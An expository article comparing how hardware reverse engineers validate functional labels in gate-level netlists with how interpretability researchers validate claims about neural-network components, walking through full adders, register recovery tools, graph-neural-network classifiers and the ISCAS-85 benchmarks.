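# What Hardware Netlist Reverse Engineering Teaches About Validating Functional Labels in Neural Networks

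## What it means to say that a part implements a function

Hardware reverse engineering means recovering a chip's design from the finished chip. Government agencies, defence contractors and specialised firms use it to look for malicious circuitry, counterfeits and security flaws. Analysts first reconstruct a netlist, which is a list of a circuit's parts and the connections between them. They then try to work out what the parts do, such as which gates form an adder, a counter or a cipher. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to find out which parts of a trained neural network, whose internal numbers they can read, carry out which operations. Both kinds of work produce functional labels, which are claims that a given part implements a named function. Such a claim can be wrong in several separate ways.

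### Gates, words and modules

A logic gate computes a fixed function of its input bits. An AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and an XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. Gates have no memory, so a chip also needs flip-flops, which each store one bit from one clock tick to the next. *From Silicon to Netlist and Beyond* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, describes the gate-level netlist, which the field calls a "sea of gates", as gates, memory cells and their interconnections.

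Engineers design above this level, writing a register-transfer level (RTL) description in terms of words and operations. A word is a group of bits that represents one value, such as an 8-bit number, and one line of RTL may add two of them. Synthesis software turns that line into a module, a group of gates that performs one operation, and then merges and optimises the gates. *HWRE-Bench* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that synthesis drops the names, the hierarchy, the word-level structure and the generator parameters, which are the settings used to produce variants of one general design. The result is a flattened netlist. *Highway to HAL* (Wallat, Albartus and colleagues, 2019), which introduced an open-source tool for netlist analysis, notes that an analyst working from such a netlist lacks descriptive labels, module boundaries and information about how modules nest inside one another.

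None of this changes the chip's behaviour. Zhou and colleagues point out that a correct netlist is already a cycle-exact model, so anyone who simulates it gets the chip's output at every clock tick without having to understand any of the gates. Their benchmark, which tests whether AI agents can reverse-engineer hardware, therefore includes a control in which a submission that merely copies the netlist must score zero. Similarly, a neural network's weights reproduce its behaviour exactly without explaining it.

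### Neurons, attention heads and features

A neuron in a neural network takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represent each token as a list of numbers, and update these lists layer by layer. Attention heads make the updates that depend on context. Each head uses its query, key and value matrices to compute a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and each one before it. The better a token's key matches the query, the more of its value the head adds to the current position. At the end, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit.

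A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and a network may store more variables than it has neurons (superposition). Many researchers therefore work with features, which are directions in the network's internal activity that they treat as single variables, each with one meaning. They also study network circuits. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the field's vocabulary, defines a circuit as a group of components that forms a sub-network and closely replicates the full model's performance on a narrow task. "Component" here covers anything that can receive a label, from one neuron to a whole layer.

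Somebody designed the adder on a chip, and a record of its real function (the ground truth) usually exists, even if the analyst cannot see it. Training sets a neuron's weights without anyone assigning the neuron a role, and those weights need not correspond to any function that has a name.

### A one-bit full adder

The smallest useful example is the circuit that adds one column of a binary sum. A full adder takes two digits, a and b, and a carry c from the column to the right. It produces a sum bit and a new carry:

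sum = a XOR b XOR c

carry = ab + bc + ca

In the carry formula, ab means "a and b", and the plus sign means "or". Eight inputs are possible.

| a | b | c | carry | sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A common implementation of a full adder uses two XOR gates, two AND gates and an OR gate. In a flattened netlist, these gates sit among thousands of others, connected by wires with names like n417. An analyst who labels them a full adder makes four claims.

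A part has no function to name until someone decides which gates belong to it. In a full adder, the XOR and AND gates that read a and b directly form a half adder, which adds two bits and accepts no carry. If the part includes the whole full adder plus an inverter on its carry output, the carry is wrong in all eight rows of the full adder's truth table.

The next element is the input-output mapping, which assigns physical wires to the variables of the named function. If an analyst swaps the two outputs, the resulting table is wrong on six of its eight rows. The inputs a, b and c are interchangeable in both formulas, so the analyst cannot tell which wire is the incoming carry from what the five gates compute, but can tell from the neighbouring cells. In a multi-bit adder, the carry output of one cell feeds an input of the next. *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional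 Analyses* (Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues, 2013) uses this pattern to join one-bit slices into whole adders. Karadağ and colleagues treat recovering the mapping as a separate problem from recognising the module.

The function itself is the two formulas. The carry formula outputs 1 whenever at least two of the three inputs are 1, so it is also a majority vote. The table alone does not establish the label "carry", which also depends on what the rest of the chip does with the wire.

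The last element of the claim is its domain, the set of inputs over which it holds. A full adder has only eight possible inputs, so an analyst can try them all. Two 32-bit words have 2⁶⁴ combinations, so analysts use formal equivalence checks, which try to prove agreement on every input. The domain may also include a condition. *Template-based circuit understanding*, by Gascón, Subramanyan and colleagues, gives the example of a circuit that adds two words for one setting of its control inputs and compares them for another. Calling this circuit an adder without stating the condition is false, and a single input with the control set to "compare" is enough to disprove it.

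Their general statement of the problem contains all four matters in one formula:

for all I, O: C(I, O) ⇒ ( ψ(I_C) ⇒ ex₃(O) = φ(ex₁(I_D), ex₂(I_D)) )

C is the extracted subcircuit, and its inputs I and outputs O fix the boundary. The inputs are divided into control inputs I_C and data inputs I_D. The mapping consists of the functions ex₁, ex₂ and ex₃, which select wires and order them as words. φ is the named function, and ψ is a condition on the control inputs. The formula means that whenever the control inputs satisfy ψ, the output word equals φ of the two input words. The procedure has to find the mapping and the condition, and the formula must then hold for every input.

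### The same four matters in an attention head

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) makes an unusually complete claim about one attention head, L10H7, in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers tend to predict "love", because that word has just appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". This claim can be divided in the same way as claims in chip analysis, although the paper does not use that field's vocabulary.

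The boundary is one attention head, and mainly its direct effect on the output, because most of the head's influence on the model's accuracy came through that path rather than through later components. In the mapping, the query represents the token the model is about to predict, the key represents the identity of an earlier token, and the output is a change in logits. The function is to lower the score of any token that the model predicts and that has already appeared in the text. The domain is OpenWebText, an open replication of GPT-2's training data.

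The researchers drew part of their evidence for the mapping and the function from the weights. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the query for a predicted token matched that token's key better than any other key. For 84.70%, attending to a token put it among the ten tokens that the head suppressed most. They then removed everything the head does except the mechanism they had described, and compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average. By this measure, the described mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect.

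A circuit that gets one row of the truth table wrong is not a full adder. The 76.9%, by contrast, is an average share of an effect over a large body of text, so it does not show which inputs the description fails on. McDougall and colleagues say that they do not explain precisely when, or how strongly, the head suppresses copying in different contexts.

Testing on a narrow domain can also make a part appear to implement a function it doesn't. *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) looked for attention heads that help a model settle the meaning of an ambiguous word, as "marinated" does for "lamb". In the original sentences, the helpful word always came directly before the ambiguous one, so a head that finds the disambiguating word would behave the same as one that simply attends to the previous word. To distinguish them, the researchers inserted filler ("kind of") between the words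 and moved the clue into a verb. The candidate heads in a 14-million-parameter model showed limited robustness to these changes, while several heads in a 410-million-parameter model kept tracking the clue. Yet disabling the candidate heads damaged disambiguation in both models, and more clearly in the smaller one. The smaller model's heads therefore contributed to disambiguation, but calling them "disambiguation heads" would overstate what they do.

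### Active, influential, or computing

That result separates three claims of different strength that the same label can cover. The weakest is that a part is active when X occurs. A stronger claim is that the part affects X. Testing this requires an intervention, in which a researcher changes an internal value while the network runs and records what happens. Ablation removes the value, and patching replaces it with one from another input. The strongest claim is that the part computes X on a stated set of inputs.

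The adder shows how much these differ. Suppose all eight inputs occur equally often. The carry output is 1 in three of the four rows where a is 1, and in one of the four where a is 0. "The carry wire is active when a is 1" is therefore a fair statistical description but a poor account of what the wire does. The sum output is 1 in exactly half the rows whatever the value of a, so its correlation with a is zero, even though flipping a always flips the sum. Flipping a changes the carry in half the cases. These results are good evidence that a influences both outputs, but they don't identify the carry as the majority function of the three inputs.

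*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of separation with a ladder of causal questions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its running example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a researcher can predict refusal from a layer's activity, refusal is decodable there, but the layer may not compute it. If changing the activity changes the refusal rate, the layer has an effect under the tested conditions. That does not show that this is the mechanism of refusal or that the effect will hold for new attacks. The top rung of the ladder concerns whether a different activation would have produced a refusal on one particular prompt. The claim that a part "computes X on a stated set of inputs" differs from this because it requires agreement across the whole set.

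Showing that a part influences an output is weak evidence for a specific label, because many parts do. Cutting a chip's power supply changes the carry output, for example, but the power supply doesn't compute the carry. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) addresses this problem in models that explain their own answers. A model receives a multiple-choice question with a cue that points to a wrong option, then explains its choice. Many internal sites matter for producing fluent text, so disturbing them will alter the explanation whether or not they hold any information about the cue. The paper therefore requires that replacing the representation of one cue with that of another shift the explanation towards the new cue, and by more than a matched intervention that carries no information about which cue was present.

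Researchers often skip this step. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) audited ten papers, deliberately chosen from four lines of work. None had a section stating the assumptions under which its evidence would single out its causal claim. Instead, papers repeatedly reported a good score on some validation measure, which Lin and Liu argue is not the same as identifying the causal claim. A second audit, with two human coders and a sample of 30 papers, found a similar pattern, though the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

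### Grades of success in hardware

Chip analysts have a published vocabulary for partial success. *CRESS* (Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues, 2026) presents a scoring system for attacks that rely on reverse engineering. The system distinguishes between the results an analyst may have after working on a netlist.

| Result | What the analyst has | CRESS value |
|---|---|---|
| Flat netlist | Gates and connections only | 0.34 |
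| High-level signals | Roles of wires such as clock, reset, inputs and outputs | 0.35 |
| Partitioned netlist | Groups of gates, not yet named | 0.24 |
| Functional blocks | Groups matched to a library of modules by structure or similarity | 0.24 |
| Data paths | Signals combined into units such as buses | 0.21 |
| Control logic | The part that steers the sequence of operations | 0.21 |
| Partial functional identification | The function of some of the design | 0.11 |
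| Complete functional identification | A perfect reconstruction that permits functional or formal verification | 0.07 |

The values come from interviews with specialists, 19 of which the team could use for most questions. Each value measures how exploitable an attack is if it depends on a given result, so a result that few attackers could obtain gets a low value. An attack that needs only the bare chip removed from its package gets 0.91. The values are not probabilities that a label is correct.

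The specialists valued unnamed groups and library-matched blocks equally, and both well above partial identification. Partial identification can still be enough for some purposes. In one of the paper's case studies, an attacker who wants to plant a data leak needs to know only where the data comes from and what could trigger the leak. On this scale, the copy-suppression account of L10H7 would be a partial identification at most, since it leaves about a quarter of the head's measured effect unexplained.

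### What others have written about the comparison

The best-known comparison between interpretability and reverse engineering is about software. In June 2022 Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compared a network's parameters to a compiled program, its architecture to the processor that runs it, and its activations to the program's memory. A neuron or feature direction corresponds to a variable. Olah, who calls the essay an informal note, uses the analogy to answer the objection that a network has too many possible inputs for anyone to study its behaviour case by case. An operating system also has too many possible inputs for that, but programmers can still understand it because its code is a finite description that they can read.

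A line of code such as y = x + 5 means little until one knows what x and y stand for, and a reverse engineer must first decide how to divide memory into variables. Olah says that finding the equivalent variables in a neural network is arguably the central task of the field, and admits that "feature" is surprisingly hard to define. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car".

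The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda published notes of a call with the reverse engineer Itay Yona under the title *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Yona said that reverse engineers rarely try to recover a program's full source code, and that doing so would waste a great deal of time. Nanda had assumed this was the goal. Instead, analysts run the program on many inputs, form hypotheses about how it works inside, and look for inputs on which those hypotheses predict different results. They also use motifs as hints. For example, a block of floating-point multiplication called by code that handles images is probably decompression. The call alone would be weak evidence, but the unusual arithmetic makes it strong. Yona saw one large difference between the two fields, which is that software usually represents its inputs in standard ways, whereas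 much of the work of analyzing a network is finding the representation.

These notes mention chips only in an aside about attacks that exploit power supply or timing, and Olah's essay does not analyze them. This gap matters because a compiled program still consists of instructions, and an "add" instruction is visibly an addition, while synthesis removes even these explicit operations. Zhou and colleagues conclude that hardware differs from software in this respect in kind, not just in degree. An analyst who starts with single wires has to find out which of them form a number before asking what happens to that number. A netlist may therefore be closer than a program to Olah's description of the problem in neural networks.

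## Proposing a label from the wiring

An analyst with a flattened netlist first decides which gates and flip-flops belong together, then compares each group's wiring with that of parts whose function is known. If a group is wired like a known adder, the analyst proposes the label "adder". This method, called structural matching, lets the analyst propose labels without working out what any gate computes. However, it assumes that parts with similar wiring do similar things, and synthesis often breaks that assumption.

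### Finding the boundaries

Analysts usually treat the netlist as a graph, with gates as nodes and wires as edges. Gates inside a module tend to have many connections to each other and few to the rest of the chip, so one approach is to cut the graph where few wires cross. Azriel, Speith and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering*, describe a method that looks for the split with the fewest wires between two groups relative to the wires inside each. Finding the best split takes too long on a large graph, so the method approximates it. Another method starts with every gate in its own group and merges neighbouring groups as long as this makes the groups more distinct. Its developers adjusted the setting that controls group size for each case study. Azriel and colleagues caution that nobody has yet proved that dense regions of a netlist correspond to functional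 modules.

Another clue is which flip-flops together store a word, such as the sum from a 32-bit adder. Each bit of the sum needs its own full adder, so similar gates tend to feed the 32 flip-flops that store it. Analysts trace backwards from each flip-flop through the gates that determine its next value (its fan-in) and group flip-flops whose fan-ins look alike. Some tools then follow a candidate word forwards and backwards through the netlist to check whether the wires on either side also form words.

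Flip-flops in the same word also tend to share a clock, a reset and an enable signal, which determines when they store a new value. This clue is too coarse to use alone, because a whole module may share one reset.

The last clue, a feedback loop, helps analysts find control logic. Designers often build the control part of a chip as a finite state machine, which is always in one of a fixed number of states, such as "idle", "load" or "encrypt". The next state depends on the current state and the machine's inputs, so the flip-flops that store the state must have a path from their outputs back to their inputs. Analysts search for such loops with standard graph algorithms. But a counter also contains a loop, because its next value is its current value plus one. One refinement in the survey keeps only the loops that control other parts of the chip. On a single microcontroller, it still produced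 36 candidate state machines.

### Matching against a library

Once analysts have a candidate group, they can compare its wiring with a library of known parts. The strict version of this search is called subgraph isomorphism, and it treats each library part as a small graph. A full adder, for example, has five gates. The algorithm looks for five gates in the netlist that match the adder's gates one to one, with the same gate type in each pair and a counterpart in the netlist for every wire in the adder.

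In a netlist of 10,000 gates, there are about 10²⁰ ways to choose five gates in order, which is too many to try. The general problem is NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm solves every case quickly. SubGemini, an early program that Azriel and colleagues describe, labels each device with its type and each wire with its number of connections, then rules out any place where the labels don't fit. Circuits are regular enough for this to work well in practice. SubGemini's developers used it to find gates among transistors, and later researchers adapted it to look for larger parts.

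Exact matching also fails if a circuit has just one extra inverter. Netlists recovered from real chips contain errors, and no library can hold every variant of every module. Researchers therefore began to score how similar two graphs are, for example by estimating how many changes would turn one into the other. Azriel and colleagues call the results promising for circuits of a few thousand gates, but note that the method only produces candidates for a person to investigate.

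Learned classifiers go further by using labelled examples to infer what adders have in common. An early neural network in the survey was 97 to 99% accurate at deciding whether a circuit contained a particular type of module. When it had to choose among nine types, its accuracy fell to between 75 and 80%.

### DANA: grouping flip-flops into registers

Albartus, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020), in *DANA Universal Dataflow Analysis for Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering*, introduced a program that finds registers, which are groups of flip-flops that together hold a word. Its input is a flattened netlist. DANA discards all the gates between flip-flops and keeps only the information that data can flow from one flip-flop to another. It then works as follows:

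1. Every flip-flop starts in its own group.
2. Nine procedures merge or split groups. For example, one merges groups that receive data from the same predecessors, and another merges groups with the same control signals. DANA runs every combination of two procedures.
3. Two rules block implausible mergers. Flip-flops in a group must share their clock and control signals, and must sit at the same estimated stage in the flow of data.
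4. The results vote. Among the groups within 10% of the highest vote, DANA picks the one that leaves the fewest flip-flops in groups smaller than eight.
5. The winning grouping becomes the new starting point, and the process repeats until the grouping stops changing or starts to cycle.

The user doesn't have to set any thresholds, which Albartus and colleagues present as an advantage over earlier tools, although the 10% margin and the minimum of eight are fixed values. In an optional "steered" mode, the analyst supplies the expected register sizes, perhaps from a datasheet.

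The team tested DANA on nine open-source designs, including ciphers, processors and OpenTitan, a complete security chip. They synthesised each design both for a chip with fixed wiring and for an FPGA, a chip that users configure after manufacture. They used two measures, which both run from 0 to 1. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how closely the groups agree with the real registers. Purity falls when a group mixes flip-flops from different registers, but it stays at 1 if every flip-flop is left on its own, so it means little without the NMI. These are the results for the fixed-wiring versions:

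| Design | Flip-flops | NMI / purity, normal | NMI / purity, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES (cipher) | 6,720 | 0.86 / 0.65 | 0.92 / 0.98 |
| DES (cipher) | 1,976 | 0.84 / 0.48 | 0.98 / 0.98 |
| PRESENT (cipher) | 151 | 0.91 / 1.00 | 0.91 / 1.00 |
| RSA (cipher) | 8,715 | 0.86 / 0.94 | 0.87 / 0.94 |
| SHA-3 (hash function) | 2,245 | 0.67 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.99 |
| edge (processor) | 2,929 | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
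| ibex (processor) | 2,354 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.96 |
| open8 (processor) | 208 | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.95 / 0.94 |
| OpenTitan | 22,134 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.89 / 0.91 |

Some of the low scores come from reasonable groupings. In DES, DANA merged a 56-bit key register and two 32-bit data registers into one 120-bit group, but it found all 16 rounds of the cipher. In SHA-3, it split one large register into a chain of roughly 32-bit pieces. The ground truth is also approximate, because the team derived it from the names the designers gave the flip-flops. Albartus and colleagues point out that an analyst working on an unknown chip gets no score.

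The team then used the wiring between registers to propose their functions. They knew from public documentation that OpenTitan contains AES-256 encryption, the hash function SHA-256, and HMAC, which uses a hash and a secret key to authenticate messages. AES-256 needs a 256-bit key and a 128-bit working state. In one cluster, a 256-bit register fed both itself and a 128-bit register, but the 128-bit register did not feed back into it. A key that changes each round and is mixed into the state would be wired this way, so the team labelled the two registers "key" and "state". Another cluster had the 512-bit and 256-bit registers expected of SHA-256. The team did not find the HMAC registers at first because they expected large ones. They later found them as groups of 32-bit registers connected to the input of the hash.

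OpenTitan's specification confirmed nearly all of this. It also showed that a 256-bit register the team had left unexplained holds a decryption key. The team had not analysed the function of any gate, but they knew which ciphers to look for, and registers that large are easy to spot. The processor's program counter, which tracks the next instruction, was harder to find. Telling DANA to favour 31-bit registers narrowed the search from about 22,000 flip-flops to 17 registers, but did not show which one was the counter.

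DANA also doesn't recover the order of the bits in a register. Speith, Langheinrich and colleagues (2025) explain in *HAL* that synthesis usually loses this order. The HAL tool now includes DANA and separate plugins that recover the bit order and identify arithmetic operations, using a solver to verify what the gates compute.

### ReIGNN: separating control from data

Flip-flops that store the state of a state machine are harder to find than registers because they don't come in groups of similar bits. Meade, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering for Hardware Security*, called isolating them the main obstacle to analysing a netlist. Their program, RELIC, looks for flip-flops that don't resemble others. It compares the fan-ins of every pair of flip-flops and classifies a flip-flop as data if enough others have a similar fan-in. The user must choose three thresholds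 and a search depth.

Dutta Chowdhury, Yang and Nuzzo (2021), in *ReIGNN*, replaced these choices with a graph neural network, which is a neural network that operates on the nodes and edges of a graph. Each gate and flip-flop starts with 26 numbers that describe its type, its connections, the types of gate around it and how central it is in the netlist. Centrality matters because control logic sends signals all over the chip. One of the two measures of centrality adds up the inverse distances to a node v from every other node u:

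C(v) = Σ 1/d(u, v)

The network then updates each node's description three times, each time averaging it with its neighbours' descriptions and applying learned weights. A final stage classifies each flip-flop as "state" or "data". A structural check then changes the label from "state" to "data" on any flip-flop that isn't part of a feedback loop.

The test set had ten designs, each synthesised under four sets of constraints and with two state encodings, for a total of 80 netlists. When the researchers tested one design, they excluded all its versions from training. The correct labels came from the RTL.

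Accuracy is a poor metric here because state flip-flops are rare. Only 15 of the 2,994 flip-flops in the design aes store state, so a program that labeled every flip-flop "data" would be 99.5% accurate. Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues instead report sensitivity, which is the share of state flip-flops found, and balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and the share of data flip-flops correctly classified. On the combined set of 80 netlists, ReIGNN averaged 97.5% sensitivity and 96.9% balanced accuracy. RELIC's average sensitivity on the designs with one flip-flop per state ranged from 24% to 88%, depending on the thresholds.

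Even high scores can leave many false candidates. On aes, ReIGNN found 14 or 15 of the 15 state flip-flops but also flagged between 9 and 11 data flip-flops, so about four in ten of its positives were wrong. The graph neural network in *RELIC-GNN* (Pan, Dong and colleagues, 2025) found every state flip-flop, but only 30.49% of the flip-flops it flagged were state flip-flops. This trade-off can be sensible for a first pass, because a missed state flip-flop makes the reconstructed state machine incorrect, whereas extra flip-flops mainly slow the reconstruction.

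ReIGNN's worst result was on a serial-port controller called uart. It found all the state flip-flops but misclassified about half of the data flip-flops, so its balanced accuracy was only 74.57%. Most of the errors came from counters, and the loop check couldn't correct them because counters do have feedback loops. Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that a counter is a state machine, but they define its flip-flops as data because they don't hold the state of the control logic. That distinction depends on what the rest of the chip uses the counter's value for, which the wiring alone doesn't show.

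### GNN-RE: a module type for every gate

The third program tries to find boundaries and labels at once. *GNN-RE* (Alrahis, Sengupta and colleagues, 2021) trained a graph neural network to assign each gate to a type of module: adder, subtractor, multiplier, comparator or control logic. A boundary then lies wherever the label changes. The input for each gate is 33 numbers that cover its connections to the circuit's external inputs and outputs, its number of incoming and outgoing wires, and the types of gate up to two steps away. The method assumes that the analyst knows roughly what the chip does and can build a training set with similar modules.

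The researchers generated most of their circuits themselves. The largest collection combined 37 designs with a total of 104,727 gates, and they held back 6,538 of them for testing. GNN-RE labelled an average of 98.82% of gates correctly across nine collections. When the team withheld a style of adder from training, the network correctly labelled 99.62% of the gates in a ripple-carry adder, where the carry passes from bit to bit, and 87.28% in a carry-skip adder, where it can jump over several bits. An exact search of a library without these designs would have missed both adders.

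Results for some individual types are weaker than the average. In one collection, 98.02% of gates had the right label, but only 86.42% of those labelled "adder" belonged to one. Multipliers are large, so a program that recognises them well gets most gates right. Azriel and colleagues warn against judging results by counting gates because regular arithmetic can make up most of a chip, while the small, irregular control circuits are likely to contain more of the information an analyst wants.

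Confusion between adders and multipliers accounted for 58% of GNN-RE's errors. The two types have almost the same mix of gates, and a multiplier has to add up partial products. In c6288, a multiplier from a set of public benchmarks, GNN-RE labelled 89% of the gates "multiplier" and 11% "adder". The researchers took a majority vote and counted the circuit as correctly classified. *ISCAS-85 C6288 16x16 Multiplier*, a description of this benchmark, shows that its 2,406 gates form 240 full and half adders. Both labels are defensible for a single gate, since it belongs to a small adder within the larger multiplier.

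Alrahis and colleagues also tested GNN-RE on circuits protected by logic locking, which inserts extra gates so that a circuit works correctly only with a secret key. After training on locked circuits, GNN-RE still labelled 93.83% of gates correctly and, by majority vote, every circuit. A locked adder doesn't reliably add with the wrong key, but GNN-RE would still label it an adder because the label depends on the wiring, not the output.

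### Reconstructing the ISCAS-85 circuits

c6288 is one of the ISCAS-85 benchmarks, ten circuits that researchers used for years to compare methods of generating tests for chips. They were available only as gate-level netlists, the largest with about 3,500 gates. In 1999, three researchers at the University of Michigan published an account of how they had worked backwards to high-level designs. The models are on the website *ISCAS High-Level Models*, by Hansen, Yalcin and Hayes, which divides each netlist into standard blocks and names the function of each block.

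Most of the work was manual. According to Azriel and colleagues, the team looked for standard components from manufacturers' databooks and for repeated copies of blocks they had already identified. They then traced control signals and buses (groups of wires that carry a word) from the known blocks into the unknown ones. They also used the original wire names, which were still in the benchmark files.

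*ISCAS-85 C880 8-Bit ALU* shows how familiar parts helped in proposing labels. An arithmetic logic unit (ALU) performs one of several operations on its input words, depending on its control signals. The 74181, a well-known commercial ALU, contains a carry-lookahead module, which works out carries in advance instead of waiting for them to pass from bit to bit. A similar module in c880 was therefore no surprise. The core of c880 also resembles a standard part, the 74283 adder.

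The evidence for c499's label included its signal equations as well as its wiring. *ISCAS-85 C499/C1355 32-Bit Single-Error-Correcting Circuit* explains that the circuit combines its 41 inputs into eight internal signals. The equations for these signals match a published Hamming code, a scheme that adds check bits to data so that a receiver can locate an error. Each single-bit error produces a different pattern on the eight signals, and the circuit inverts the corresponding output bit. The analysis also ruled out a broader label because c499 corrects single errors but has no logic to report that an error has occurred.

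Other circuits turned out to have several functions. *c1908 Benchmark Circuit* describes a 16-bit circuit that corrects single errors and detects double ones. *High-Level Model of c3540* describes an 8-bit ALU that can add both binary and decimal-coded numbers, and *High-Level Model of c5315* describes a 9-bit ALU that also computes the parity of its results. The function of c6288 was already known, so reverse engineering contributed the internal arrangement of its adders.

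Hansen and colleagues thank Hussain Al-Asaad and Jonathan Hauke for checking the models but don't describe the checks on their website. The models are executable, so other researchers can still simulate them alongside the original netlists and compare the outputs. Azriel and colleagues doubt that the manual approach would work on modern chips, which have millions of gates and come from automatic synthesis instead of a databook.

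### How synthesis misleads

Synthesis software chooses gates to make a chip small, fast or efficient, and keeps the wiring recognisable only by accident. One consequence is that the same operation can look different in two places. The benchmarks c499 and c1355 have the same overall function, but c499 has 202 gates and c1355 has 546. In c1355, four NAND gates replace each XOR gate. A NAND gate outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, and four of them can reproduce XOR:

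n = NAND(a, b)

a XOR b = NAND(NAND(a, n), NAND(b, n))

A search for the XOR gates of c499 would find nothing in c1355. Converting both netlists to a small common set of gates, as RELIC does, removes some differences in gate choice but not differences between whole designs, such as a ripple-carry adder and a carry-lookahead adder. When Albartus and colleagues added the shape of the logic between flip-flops to the clues DANA uses, the results got worse for virtually all designs.

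Synthesis can also remove the boundary an analyst is looking for. Narayanan, Nathamuni Venkatesan and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse Engineering Word-Level Models from Look-Up Table Netlists*, give the example of a unit that adds or subtracts depending on a control signal. In a chip with fixed wiring, the unit may contain separate selector gates that choose between the two operations. An FPGA builds its logic from lookup tables, small memories that can each represent any function of a few inputs, and these can absorb the selector. The unit may then have no separate adder or subtractor to find. On real designs, the team's tools, which analyse what the logic computes as well as how it is wired, assigned between 34% and 100% of the elements to a known operation or module.

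Conversely, different operations can look alike. FPGAs have dedicated chains of carry logic, and Narayanan and colleagues show that addition, subtraction and comparison all use them. The operations differ in the logic at the inputs and in which outputs the rest of the circuit uses.

A clear example from the ISCAS-85 set is c2670. *c2670 Benchmark Circuit* describes a comparator that decides whether one 12-bit number, Y, is greater than another, X. It contains a standard carry-lookahead adder, which inverts every bit of X and adds Y. Inverting 12 bits turns X into 4095 − X, so the sum is

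(4095 − X) + Y = 4095 + (Y − X)

A 12-bit adder produces a carry when the sum reaches 4096, which happens here exactly when Y is greater than X. The comparator uses this carry as its result. A structural match would correctly find an adder, but an analyst would be wrong to conclude that this part of the chip exists to add numbers.

A structural match therefore gives the analyst a candidate boundary and a function worth testing on it. The match may leave the order of the bits unknown, and it doesn't show which inputs or control settings the function holds for. Albartus and colleagues could check their candidates against OpenTitan's specification. Without a specification, an analyst has to examine what the gates compute. Subramanyan and colleagues did this when they generalised the Michigan team's search for repeated blocks to blocks that compute the same function with different gates.

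## Identifying a function from what the part computes

Two circuits with different gates can compute the same function, so an analyst who compares functions instead of wiring can give both the same label. Subramanyan and colleagues built a tool that does this across a whole flattened netlist and lists the adders, selectors, counters, memories and other modules it finds. They assumed the analyst has a datasheet that roughly describes the chip and its pins, but no RTL. The tool first locates places where a module might be, often from the connections alone, then checks whether the gates there behave like the labeled module.

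### Cuts and one-bit functions

Every wire in a chip carries some function of other wires, but which function depends on how far back the analyst traces. The analyst stops at a cut, which is a set of wires upstream of a gate whose values together determine the gate's output.

The carry output of a full adder is an example. In the five-gate version, four gates produce it:

n = a XOR b

p = ab

m = nc

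carry = p + m

The carry wire has several cuts, and each gives a different description of it:

| Cut | The carry as a function of the cut |
|---|---|
| p, m | p + m |
| p, n, c | p + nc |
| a, b, m | ab + m |
| a, b, c | ab + bc + ca |

All four descriptions are correct, but an analyst who stops at p and m finds an OR gate. To find the carry function of a full adder, the analyst has to use the cut a, b, c.

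The tool builds a gate's cuts by combining the cuts of the gates that feed it, and keeps those with at most six wires. Gates in the test netlists had 15 to 35 such cuts on average. A higher limit would have produced far more cuts, and Subramanyan and colleagues note that most of the one-bit functions that designers repeat to build wider modules have fewer than six inputs.

A cut of three wires has a truth table of eight rows. The next step is to compare tables without knowing which wire is a, which is b and which is c:

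| a | b | c | ab + bc + ca | ab + c | bc + a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The truth table's output column, read downwards, is 01010111 for ab + c and 00011111 for bc + a. The strings differ, but the functions are the same once the inputs are renamed. A simple way to detect this is to write out the string for all six orders of the inputs and keep the smallest. Both functions then give 00011111. The carry function gives 00010111 in every order because its inputs are interchangeable, so it can't match either of them.

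This procedure, called Boolean matching, comes from synthesis, where software uses it to choose gates for a function. The tool groups all the cuts in the netlist whose functions differ only in input order, then compares each group with a library. A match covers every row of the table, so rebuilding the full adder from NAND gates would not affect it, but inverting an input would. If b arrives inverted, as it does in a subtractor, the carry column becomes 01001101. No reordering of the inputs turns this back into 00010111, so the library needs a separate entry.

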